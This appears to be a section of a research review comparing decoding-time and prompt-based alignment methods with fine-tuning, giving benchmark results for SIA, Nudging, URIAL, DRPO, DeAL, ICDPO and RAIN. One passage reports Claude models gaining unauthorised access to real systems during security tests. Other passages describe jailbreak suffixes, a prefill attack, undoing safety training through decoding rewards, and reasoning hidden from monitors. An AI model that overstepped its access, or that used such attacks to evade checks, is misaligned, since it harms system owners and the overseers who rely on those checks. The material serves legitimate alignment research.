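*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) compares its method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), with tuned versions released by the models' own developers. This avoids the problem of comparing a method with a model that the researchers tuned themselves. (This is a different Hu from the *CARE* author.) SIA reweights tokens, as other methods described earlier do, but only where the base model is unsure what to write next, and it never rewinds.

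SIA measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability the base model gives to token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Where $H_t$ exceeds a threshold, the system draws the next token from

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\,\exp\!\big(w\,V(x,y_{1:t})\big)$$

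where $V$ is a trained value model's estimate for the text including the candidate token, and $w$ is the strength, set to 1. To save computation, the value model scores only the ten likeliest candidates. Everywhere else, the base model writes as usual. The best threshold was usually around 1.0, which is the entropy of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens.

In the barking dog example, suppose that after "You could" the base model gives "poison", "ask" and "call" equal probability. The entropy is 1.10, so the system steers. With values of −1, +1 and +1, the probability of "poison" falls from 33% to 6%. If the base model instead gave "poison" a probability of 95% and "ask" 5%, the entropy would be only 0.20 and the system would not steer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that high-probability tokens can have large effects too. In practice, harmful requests tended to produce higher entropy,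 especially early in the answer, so SIA steered more often on safety questions than on ordinary ones.

The tests cover harmful requests (HEx-PHI), general instructions (AlpacaEval) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For the Qwen3 family, steering 20–40% of tokens was enough to match or beat the official tuned versions on most of these tests. Most of the scores came from a reward model, but GPT-4o also rated 100 answers per test, giving each a single score from 1 to 10 for harmlessness, helpfulness and detail.

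| Model and test | Base | Base with SIA | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | 3.27 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 6.66 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, HEx-PHI | 6.63 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 7.17 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HEx-PHI | 1.53 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AlpacaEval | 3.99 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

Decoding-time alignment beats tuning most clearly for Qwen3-1.7B on harmful requests. On AlpacaEval, both Qwen3 models are effectively tied with their tuned versions. The two judges gave conflicting results for Qwen3-4B on HEx-PHI, where the reward model scored the tuned version higher (17.92 against 15.45). Llama-3.2-3B improved a great deal but still scored well below its tuned version. The reward model rated its safety more favorably than GPT-4o did, and Hu and colleagues count the Llama family as level with its tuned versions on safety,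 but not on helpfulness or honesty.

The Qwen3 models may have caught up when the Llama models did not because the Qwen3 base models already write much like assistants. Asked for help with hacking a company's database, the 4B base model refused and introduced itself as "an AI language model programmed by OpenAI". Qwen3 was made by a Chinese company, so this answer suggests that the pretraining data contained many chatbot conversations. The Llama-3.2-3B base model, asked how to wrap a present neatly, compared the task to a problem in calculus. Steering a Qwen3 base model may therefore bring out assistant behaviour that it learned at an earlier stage of training. The LLaMA base models of 2023 were rather different, which makes it hard to read SIA's results as progress over RAIN's.

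SIA also needs training. Hu and colleagues trained a value model as large as the model it guides, on about 117,000 answers scored by a reward model. This took a few hours on one graphics processor, which is little compute by the standards of post-training, but SIA is still not the data-free method that Li and colleagues aimed for. The reward also depends heavily on the scorer. On 100 AlpacaEval instructions, Qwen3-1.7B's average reward was 1.81 without guidance, −9.57 with ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, and 5.53 with the trained value model at every token.

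The value model was trained using one reward model from the Skywork series, and most of the evaluation used another. The two may favor similar answers, so the GPT-4o ratings matter more than their small sample suggests. All answers were limited to 256 tokens, so the results don't show how well a steered base model would perform in a long answer or conversation.

### When guidance makes a model worse

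In *To Intervene or Not* (June 2026), Gan, Li and Luo tested a less compute-intensive kind of guide, a small tuned model that helps a larger base model. They began with a method called Nudging. Whenever the base model's most likely token has a probability below 40%, Nudging uses the small model's most likely token instead. They evaluated it with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks.

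Some pairs improved a lot and others got worse. When a small Qwen model guided a larger Qwen base model, results fell on every benchmark. On TruthfulQA, one of the main base models answered 58% of questions correctly by itself and at most 51% with any of its three guides. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so a single drop of that size could be due to chance, but all three guides lowered the score.

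The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, show how far guidance can fall short of tuning even when it helps.

| Guide and base model | Base alone | Nudging | Blending | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 11% | 27% | 31% | 87% |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 32% | 54% | 56% | 86% |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 11% | 59% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 32% | 67% | 67% | 86% |

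"Blending" refers to BlendIn, the remedy Gan and colleagues propose. Instead of replacing the base model's token outright, it averages the two models' probabilities and gives more weight to the more confident one. It helped mainly on the difficult pairs. The largest gain they report, 50%, is a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers out of 100. On the full test sets the gains were 0 to 4%, mostly within the margin of error, and there was no gain on GSM8K. The guides had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so a stronger guide might do better. Gan and colleagues still conclude that methods of this kind can't yet fully replace fine-tuning.

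They also found that pairs in which the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse, so a high share is a useful warning sign. The correlation was statistically significant on three benchmarks. They attribute it to bad suggestions, which lead the base model into unfamiliar text, where it becomes uncertain again and needs more guidance. This is the snowballing problem from the start of the report, with the guide as the source of the error. Limiting interventions to 15% of tokens made results worse (Llama guiding Gemma fell from 67% to 58%), because the limit discarded good suggestions along with bad ones.

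SIA did well while steering 20–40% of tokens, so steering that many is not inherently harmful. The difference probably arises because SIA's value model only reorders tokens that are already likely under the base model, whereas a Nudging guide can insert a word that is very unlikely under it. Neither system can delete a bad choice afterwards. Rewinding might help if something could detect the bad choice, but neither study tested it.

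### What each approach can change

Decoding methods perform worst on behaviour that the base model rarely produces. Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of one in a million, that answer has a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and $\beta=0.1$. The shared target raises the answer's probability to about 2.2%. A model tuned to the target would need one draft per question, while rejection sampling would need about 21,600. Rewinding can narrow the gap if the answer is rare because it requires six separate choices, each with a one-in-ten chance. With a perfect scorer for partial text, the search would need about ten tries per choice, or 60 in total.

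RAIN's main result hardly tests this limit, since LLaMA 30B already answered most of the questions harmlessly. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* provides a better test. Its method uses a reward model's gradients to select tokens to insert at points where the language model is uncertain. Under prefilling attacks on a tuned Llama model, 26% of attacks succeeded with this method, compared with 38% when the system could only choose among the model's own samples. So the limit applies to search, and other decoding methods can partly avoid it. Tuning has a similar limit because reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces during training, which is one reason developers usually start with written examples.

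The evidence favours tuning for new skills. In the GSM8K table, the blended systems score 19 to 56 points below the tuned versions, and Llama-3.2-3B remained less helpful than its tuned version after steering. Some of the mathematics gap may come from practice problems in post-training, which are not alignment in the narrow sense. The gap still matters to a buyer comparing whole systems, because a tuned model comes with both the alignment and the mathematics training.

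Long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps and uses tools, are difficult for both approaches. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and another in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The evaluators had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed both its own operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Extensive training had evidently not removed either tendency in the models.

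Rewinding would not necessarily have done so. A system can delete a sentence from a draft, but it can't take back an email it has sent or a command that has run on someone else's computer, so it would have to check each action before carrying it out. Each action might also look innocent by itself. This is an argument rather than a measured result, because RAIN and SIA were built for single answers. Hwang and colleagues, whose work on agents is the closest evidence, did not measure safety.

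When the policy changes, a self-evaluating system needs only a new prompt. SIA is less flexible because a new policy would probably require new scores and a new value model. Tuned models can lag behind their developers' stated wishes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters reporting, reports OpenAI's admission that its current models do not yet fully reflect its newly updated guidelines. A decoding system could adopt a new rule the same day, but only if the scorer could apply the rule correctly, and a 30-billion-parameter model from 2023 would have had trouble judging anything much subtler than whether a text was harmful.

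The methods also differ in the access they need to the model. Ordinary tuning requires the weights or a provider willing to run the training. Best-of-N needs only finished answers, while RAIN and SIA also need token probabilities and control over how the text continues. Because decoding-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged, anyone who holds them can remove it by running the base model without the search. Tuning offers only a little more protection, as *CARE*'s deliberately bad version of Qwen illustrates.

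Decoding methods are arguably easier to audit than tuning. A rewinding system can log every rejected passage with its score and replacement, and an auditor can read the scoring prompt. Tuning spreads its changes over billions of weights and leaves no comparable record. But the log doesn't show why the scorer gave each score. A scorer that reads only text also misses any reasoning the model doesn't write out, and Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this is a growing problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

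### What leading developers do in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both write down how their models should behave and then train them accordingly. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. The company uses it at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to produce training data for future models, including example answers and, much as in RLAIF, rankings of possible answers.

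Anthropic does not claim that this always works. It tells readers to keep the "gap between intention and reality" in mind and lists evaluations, safeguards against misuse and interpretability tools as further protection.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says it sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users direct the models within those boundaries. Users therefore still convey much of what they want through instructions at the time of use.

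Developers add monitors on top of training. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers automated monitoring that reviews the models' internal use after the fact, and classifiers that can block it. Lindsey describes work on monitors that inspect a model's internal activations. A blocking classifier stops the model, whereas the guard in *CARE* has it try again.

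## Combining decoding-time steering with prompts

A search works poorly when the model rarely generates a good continuation. A prompt changes what the model generates, so it can shorten the search, and the search can reject bad answers that the model writes despite the prompt. CARE's self-criticism prompt already works this way, but only after a failed check.

### How a prompt shortens a search

Suppose a share $s$ of a model's drafts for a question is acceptable, and a perfect scorer checks the drafts one at a time. The average number of tries until one passes is

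$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,(1-s)^{k-1}s=\frac{1}{s}$$

If one draft in ten is acceptable, the system needs ten tries on average. A prompt that raises the share to one in two cuts the average to two. The same calculation applies to a single chunk in a tree search.

Tuning and decoding share a target formula, in which the prompt changes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the scorer supplies $r$. Suppose a prompt shifts the starting probabilities in the barking dog example from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. With the same rewards and $\beta=1$, the target probability of the poison answer falls from 18% to 2%, and rejection sampling takes about 1.4 drafts instead of 2.6.

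Because real scorers make mistakes, a prompt that makes acceptable drafts more common can improve the final output as well as reduce computation. Suppose a scorer has LLaMA 30B's accuracy of 81% and errs equally often on good and bad drafts. If 10% of drafts are acceptable, only 32% of those it passes will be. If a prompt raises the share of acceptable drafts to 50%, 81% of those it passes will be acceptable. With LLaMA 7B's accuracy of 52%, the shares among passed drafts are 11% and 52%, so nearly all the improvement comes from the prompt. This assumes that the prompt doesn't make drafts harder to score, which it might if it made bad answers sound polite.

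### What three examples can do

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had the tuned version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 instructions. At each position, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2%. Many of the exceptions, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", set the tone or structure of the answer. The two models differed most near the beginning of the answer.

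The base model always continued text that the tuned model had written, so its own mistakes could not accumulate. In a 100-token answer, about 22 tokens would still differ from the base model's first choice, and a single early "sorry" can determine whether the answer is a refusal. This is good evidence that a base model can continue an answer that starts well, but not that it would write a good start on its own.

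Their prompting method, URIAL, tries to supply the missing start. It places a system prompt and three fixed examples, 1,011 tokens in all, before the user's question. The system prompt asks for helpful, honest and harmless answers. One example explains renewable energy, another covers how a detective can question a suspect lawfully, and the third answers a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. That answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests alternatives. Because the text is the same for every question, the system can keep it in the KV cache.

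GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. Averaged over all six ratings, Mistral 7B with URIAL scored 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its tuned version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL also scored higher than its tuned version (4.74 against 4.67), but Llama-2-7B scored lower (4.33 against 4.47). On safety, Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with a bare question-and-answer template, 4.29 with URIAL's three examples and 4.97 with eight, although the eight examples lowered its other scores slightly.

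### Searching for the prompt instead of the answer

Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, apply search to the prompt itself. Their method, DRPO, runs once per model, before any user asks a question. It starts with 16 example questions and uses beam search to improve their answers. GPT-4 Turbo scores each version of an answer on the criteria it considers relevant to the question, then rewrites the answer accordingly. DRPO then improves the system prompt in the same way, testing it on questions from a set of 180. When a user asks a question, the system adds the two most similar examples to the prompt.

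The table gives average scores on the same 800 ordinary instructions, without safety. "Basic prompt" means a short instruction with no examples.

| Model | Base, basic prompt | Base, URIAL | Base, DRPO | Tuned, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 | 3.78 | 3.88 | 4.07 |

DRPO raised two of the three base models above their tuned versions, but not the newest one. URIAL scored below the tuned version on all three, including the two models where it had scored higher in the original study. Singla and colleagues used a newer and stricter version of GPT-4 as the judge, so URIAL's earlier lead evidently depended on how the answers were graded. All five component scores for URIAL on Llama 3 8B are identical to those listed for the tuned Mistral model, which suggests a copying error.

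A version of GPT-4 Turbo also graded the final answers, so DRPO may have learned to produce answers that this grader scores highly. GPT-4 Turbo is itself a tuned model, and it wrote 13 of the 16 starting examples. DRPO relies so much on a stronger model that the term "self-alignment" overstates how much the model aligns itself.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples. With the optimised examples but only a basic system prompt, Mistral 7B still scored 4.04. A system prompt optimised for Llama 2 worked almost as well on Mistral (4.03) as Mistral's own. So a developer could reuse the examples on a new model without repeating the search.

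### Where prompts fall short of tuning

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. On the first turn, URIAL beat the tuned version only for Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with URIAL, while its tuned version scored 8.27.

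Results were worse on the second turn. Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.31 against 7.73, and even the base version of GPT-4 scored only 5.04, against 9.03 for the tuned GPT-4. URIAL's examples contain only one exchange each, which probably explains part of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose to 6.44.

Adding examples to the prompt stopped improving first-turn scores after about 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving with thousands. With only a few examples, prompting was competitive with fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, it beat fine-tuning when both used between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompted result.

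The model also learns more than style from the examples. When the researchers paired each of six example questions with the answer to another, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13.

Some of URIAL's success came from Lin and colleagues' decoding settings, which always chose the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, a later Mistral 7B base model scored 6.61 on the first turn, not far below its 7.00 with URIAL. Sampling from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1 made the base model's answers worse even with URIAL, but hardly affected the tuned model's. Rewinding needs varied candidates, and a system that raises the temperature to get them may lose some of the improvement from the prompt.

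In newer tests, prompting was least adequate for small models. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, compared URIAL with tuned models in four languages. In English, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.85 with URIAL and 4.62 after tuning, while Llama 3.2 1B averaged 2.70 and 4.20. The scores were almost equal for EuroLLM 9B (4.27 with URIAL and 4.29 after tuning), possibly because its developers had not trained it on preferences. Safety held up well in English for the larger models, but Llama's safety score with URIAL was 1.24 points lower in Spanish. A search that repeatedly checked answers might recover some of that loss if its scorer worked in Spanish.

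### Prompts and lookahead together

The most direct evidence on combining the two comes from *DeAL* (Decoding-time Alignment) by Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024). (This is a different Huang from the author of the best-of-N study.) DeAL considers the $k$ most probable next tokens. For each one, the model writes a short continuation by greedy decoding, and a scorer rates the longer text. The system keeps the token with the highest

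$$c(y_t)=\log P(y_{1:t}\mid p)+\lambda\,h(y_{1:t+l},p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $l$ is the number of tokens DeAL looks ahead, $h$ is the score and $\lambda$ is its weight. DeAL then discards the continuations and repeats the process for the next token. Like RAIN, it looks ahead before keeping text it can't revise later. This takes a lot of computation, since with $k=5$ and $l=32$ the model generates about 160 tokens for every one it keeps.

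Huang and colleagues treat the prompt as the starting point of the search and say that a good starting point makes an acceptable answer easier to find. To test this, they asked two instruction-tuned models to summarise 176 news articles in at most ten words. They stated the limit in the prompt, enforced it through the scorer, or did both. Human raters judged whether each summary was faithful to its article.

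| Model | Measure | Prompt only | DeAL only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-instruct | Within the limit | 16% | 44% | 73% |
| Falcon-7B-instruct | Faithful | 79% | 48% | 72% |
| MPT-7B-instruct | Within the limit | 3% | 53% | 53% |
| MPT-7B-instruct | Faithful | 86% | 79% | 86% |

With the prompt and the search combined, Falcon met the limit in 73% of cases, compared with the 53% expected if the two methods had failed independently. For MPT, the same calculation gives 54%, and the observed rate was 53%. MPT had largely ignored the instruction, so the prompt could add very little to the search.

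Faithfulness scores were also higher when DeAL was combined with the instruction. Without the instruction, Falcon's most likely tokens led towards long summaries, and DeAL had to force them to be short. For an article that described a poet born in 1714, DeAL alone produced a summary about a "1714-died poet", while adding the instruction produced "Wall hanging to celebrate Rob Donn's life and work." For MPT, the instruction raised faithfulness from 79% to 86%, but a difference of that size could be chance.

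### Harmlessness and the loss of helpfulness

For harmlessness, Huang and colleagues replaced the word count with small reward models trained on the HH data. They trained one to reward harmless answers, another to reward helpful ones, and a third on both kinds of comparison. MPT-7B-instruct generated the answers, and people judged them. HarmfulQ is a set of purely malicious questions.

| Method | Harmless, HarmfulQ | Harmless, HH | Helpful, HH |
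|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Safety prompt | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| DeAL, joint reward | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Rewarding harmlessness alone eliminated harmful answers to the malicious questions, but only 23% of answers to the ordinary questions were helpful. This reward gives evasive replies the top score, as RAIN's harm prompt can. Rewarding helpfulness alone made the model more willing to assist with malicious requests. Weighting the two separate rewards equally gave 77% harmless on HarmfulQ and 48% helpful, and the jointly trained reward did better on every measure. The percentages are consistent with only 30 questions per test, in which case differences of three or four answers mean little.

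The safety prompt nearly doubled helpfulness and added almost no computation, so it would make sense to combine it with the harmlessness reward. Huang and colleagues don't report that combination, but they do test each method against a simple attack that adds the words "Assistant: To do that," to the end of a malicious question. Under this attack, 17% of answers were harmless without any protection, 20% with the safety prompt and 73% with DeAL. The added words push the model's proposals back towards compliance, which cancels most of the prompt's effect, but the scorer still rejects many of the results.

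### How much of the gain comes from each part

Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *ICDPO*, combined example answers with a choice among several drafts, this time on base models. The examples came from LLaMA-2-chat, a tuned model. The score for each draft $y$ is

$$S(d,x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid d,x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the question, $d$ the examples and $\pi$ the frozen model. A draft scores well if the examples make it much more likely. This is DPO's log-ratio, with the prompted model in place of the tuned one, so the prompt both improves the drafts and helps to rank them.

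The table shows average scores from a separate reward model on the HH questions. The scale has no natural unit; for comparison, LLaMA-2-chat's own answers scored 83.6.

| Method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −36.5 | −30.7 | −11.8 |
| Best-of-N, scored with LLaMA-2-chat | −31.0 | −22.8 | 0.5 |
| Examples only | 18.1 | 57.0 | 63.7 |
| Examples and scoring | 25.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
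| Fine-tuned on LLaMA-2-chat's answers | 34.7 | 57.6 | 63.4 |

The examples account for 88–94% of the combined gain. Choosing among the base models' own drafts helped little, even with a tuned model as the scorer, presumably because so few of them were good. For LLaMA 7B, picking examples similar to the question also helped much more than scoring did, raising the combined result from 25.6 to 50.2. On this evidence, a developer with a small base model should improve the prompt before adding a search.

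The balance changes when the prompt is already good but the model follows it imperfectly. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) gave three tuned models detailed system prompts about style, values and format, and compared ways of making the models follow them. Its own method re-ranks the most likely next tokens using two signals. One comes from a small trained scorer that compares the answer so far with the system prompt. The other is the difference between a token's logit with the real system prompt and its logit with a neutral one, which amplifies the effect the prompt already has.

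GPT-4o-mini rated how well the answers followed the prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.91 with the system prompt alone, 4.04 with best-of-N and 4.32 with SyRuP. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the scores were 3.25, 3.60 and 3.95. All the methods used the same system prompts, so these are gains beyond what prompting achieved. These gains require a trained scorer, unlike Song and colleagues' method.

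### Choosing a prompt for a search

The best prompt for a single answer may not be the best one for a search. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two prompts and two questions. The first prompt succeeds 40% of the time on one question and 90% on the other, while the second succeeds 62% of the time on both. For single answers, the first prompt is better on average (65% against 62%). With a majority vote over ten answers, the first prompt drops to about 63% and the second rises to about 77%, because voting lowers accuracy on questions a prompt usually gets wrong and raises it on those it usually gets right.

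The second prompt also needs fewer tries on average. With a perfect scorer, it needs 1.6 per question, while the first needs 1.8. Hard questions dominate this average, because a question with success rate $s$ takes an expected $1/s$ tries, which grows rapidly as $s$ approaches zero. A prompt meant for use with a search should therefore raise the lowest success rates, even if it slightly lowers success on easy questions. URIAL and DRPO, by contrast, were both built for single answers.

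Mahmud and colleagues found the same reversal in practice. On a mathematics test with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one prompt was best when the model gave only a few answers, but another overtook it as the number of answers grew. On the HH questions with best-of-N, which of two prompts did better depended on how much weight the user gave to helpfulness and harmlessness.

### RAIN with an alignment prompt

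No published study appears to test RAIN with an alignment prompt. Li and colleagues state the human goal only in the self-evaluation prompt, which doesn't change the candidates the model generates. Lin and colleagues suggested in 2023 that URIAL and RAIN could work together, but did not test this.

Adding a prompt should help because it would make acceptable chunks more likely, so more searches should stop early. Small models might gain most. RAIN removed only 29% of LLaMA-2 7B's harmful answers, whereas URIAL raised the same base model's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29 out of 5. The two studies used different questions and measures, so this comparison only hints that the prompt would account for most of the improvement.

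A system that combines RAIN with URIAL should include URIAL's examples in the prompt when the model writes and leave them out when it scores. If RAIN copied the examples into its self-evaluation prompt along with the conversation, the model would have to process about 1,000 extra tokens in each new scoring context. It might also react to the example about torturing a friend instead of the answer it was supposed to judge.

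## Using these methods on tuned models, and training models to rewind

Tuned models usually generate better text than base models and may evaluate it better too, which helps a search. But they also make fewer mistakes, so the search has less to correct. Some researchers train the models further, so that they learn from the search or learn to rewind by themselves.

### RAIN on tuned models

Li and colleagues tested RAIN on LLaMA-2-chat 13B using TruthfulQA. The share of truthful answers, as judged by a fine-tuned GPT-3, rose from 69.2% to 74.1%. Almost 99% of answers were informative with or without RAIN, so the model did not become more truthful by dodging questions. If the test used all 817 TruthfulQA questions, RAIN produced about 40 more truthful answers, which is somewhat more than chance would usually produce.

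The film review test compared the base model LLaMA with two fine-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca was tuned to follow instructions, and Vicuna was tuned on ChatGPT data.

| Model | Positive reviews, ordinary decoding | Positive reviews, RAIN | Share of other reviews removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 62.1% | 82.1% | 53% |
| Alpaca 7B | 72.5% | 94.4% | 80% |
| Vicuna 7B | 64.4% | 89.1% | 69% |

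Vicuna is the most informative case. Without a search, its reviews were hardly more positive than the base model's, but RAIN improved them considerably more. The larger gain probably came from better self-evaluation or more useful alternatives rather than better first drafts.

Li and colleagues did not test Vicuna on the HH questions because its answers already scored close to the maximum. Instead, they attacked it with the Greedy Coordinate Gradient method described earlier. In one version, the attacker optimised a separate suffix for each model and request. In the other, the attacker optimised a single suffix on the 7B and 13B models together and used it for all models and requests.

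The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Suffix and decoding method | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored suffix, ordinary decoding | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| Tailored suffix, RAIN | 72% | 38% | 19% |
| Shared suffix, ordinary decoding | 80% | 79% | 34% |
| Shared suffix, RAIN | 55% | 32% | 10% |

RAIN stopped 16% of the otherwise successful tailored attacks on the smallest model and 80% on the largest. This fits the pattern on base models, where the search helped most when the model could recognise harm, although Li and colleagues do not report how accurately Vicuna judges harm.

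The attacker in these tests optimised every suffix against ordinary decoding, so the 19% figure is for attackers who don't know about RAIN's search. Li and colleagues state that they do not claim robustness to attacks designed with RAIN in mind. RAIN copies the user's question into its self-evaluation prompt, so the model also sees the suffix when it scores its own output. An attacker could therefore look for a suffix that makes the model both comply and judge the result harmless.

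### Search and prompts after RLHF

*DeAL*, the lookahead method from the previous section, directly tests search combined with RLHF. Huang and colleagues started with Dolly-v2-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, and used the same reward model, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, for RLHF and for the search.

| Method | Harmless, HarmfulQ | Helpful, HH |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33% | 43% |
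| DeAL | 83% | 53% |
| RLHF | 80% | 70% |
| RLHF and DeAL | 93% | 70% |

Combining RLHF with DeAL was the safest option and did not reduce helpfulness. But the percentages are again consistent with tests of only 30 questions. If the tests were that small, the combination gave 28 harmless answers and RLHF alone gave 24, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance could also easily explain RLHF's lead over DeAL in helpfulness, 21 answers to 16.

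The shared target formula shows what to expect when both methods use the same reward. Suppose tuning reaches its target exactly with a penalty $\beta_1$, and decoding then treats the tuned model as its starting point, with a penalty $\beta_2$. The result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(r(x,y)\Big(\frac{1}{\beta_1}+\frac{1}{\beta_2}\Big)\Big)$$

This is the target for a single method with a smaller penalty. In the barking dog example, tuning with $\beta_1=1$ gives the good answer 53% of the time, and decoding with $\beta_2=1$ raises that to 80%, the same as tuning alone with $\beta=0.5$. So the second method optimizes the same reward more strongly and doesn't correct for what that reward fails to measure. It adds something new if tuning fell short of its target, which is likely in practice, or if the scorer used in decoding detects something the reward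 model missed.

A scorer can also undo tuning. Huang and colleagues used rewards during decoding to make a fine-tuned Dolly model act against its safety training, and succeeded on all four examples they tried. This attack requires control over decoding, which commercial providers do not normally give users.

DRPO, which searches for a better prompt once per model, also helped tuned models. The table uses the same 800 ordinary instructions and five-point scale as before.

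| Tuned model | Basic prompt | URIAL | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.07 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.14 | 4.21 | 4.55 |

Singla and colleagues found that DRPO raised the scores of tuned models by 0.3 to 0.4 points, compared with about two points for the base versions. With DRPO, the base and tuned Mistral models tied at 4.06, while the tuned Llama 3 8B still scored higher than its base version (4.40 to 3.88).

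About three quarters of Llama 3 8B's gain came from higher ratings for depth and engagement, and rather little came from factual accuracy. So DRPO seems to help a tuned model mainly by guiding it to write fuller and livelier answers. These results offer no evidence about safety, because Singla and colleagues left out the scores on harmful questions after finding that every method already scored close to the maximum.

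### Where the gains shrink

A keyword test in *DeAL* separates the quality of the proposals from the quality of the scorer. Huang and colleagues asked three instruction-tuned models to write a sentence containing three to five given words. A program checked the result, so all three models had the same reliable scorer.

| Model | All words included, prompt only | With DeAL | Share of failures removed |
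|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-v2-3B | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| Falcon-7B-instruct | 62% | 80% | 47% |
| MPT-7B-instruct | 71% | 85% | 48% |

Huang and colleagues point out that the weakest model gained the most. This is true in percentage points, but the search removed a larger share of the stronger models' failures. Better proposals made the search more effective but left fewer failures to fix. I expect the same pattern for harmlessness, until hardly any harmful answers remain.

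Preventing each failure also takes more time when the model is already tuned. On the HH questions, RAIN prevented about 15 harmful answers per 100 from LLaMA 30B, and each took roughly the time of 23 ordinary answers. If a tuned model gave one harmful answer in 100, and RAIN prevented 80% of those while taking 3.8 times as long as ordinary decoding, each prevented answer would take the time of about 350 ordinary ones.

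False alarms become more common relative to correct ones. If 1% of answers are harmful and the scorer is right 95% of the time on both kinds, then out of 10,000 answers it flags 95 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones. About five out of six rewinds would replace harmless text. This wastes computation and may introduce needless caution, so an intervention on a tuned model should disturb it as little as possible. In principle, Ghosal and colleagues' method does this by choosing, among the phrases that make a safe continuation likely enough, the one that changes the model's probabilities least.

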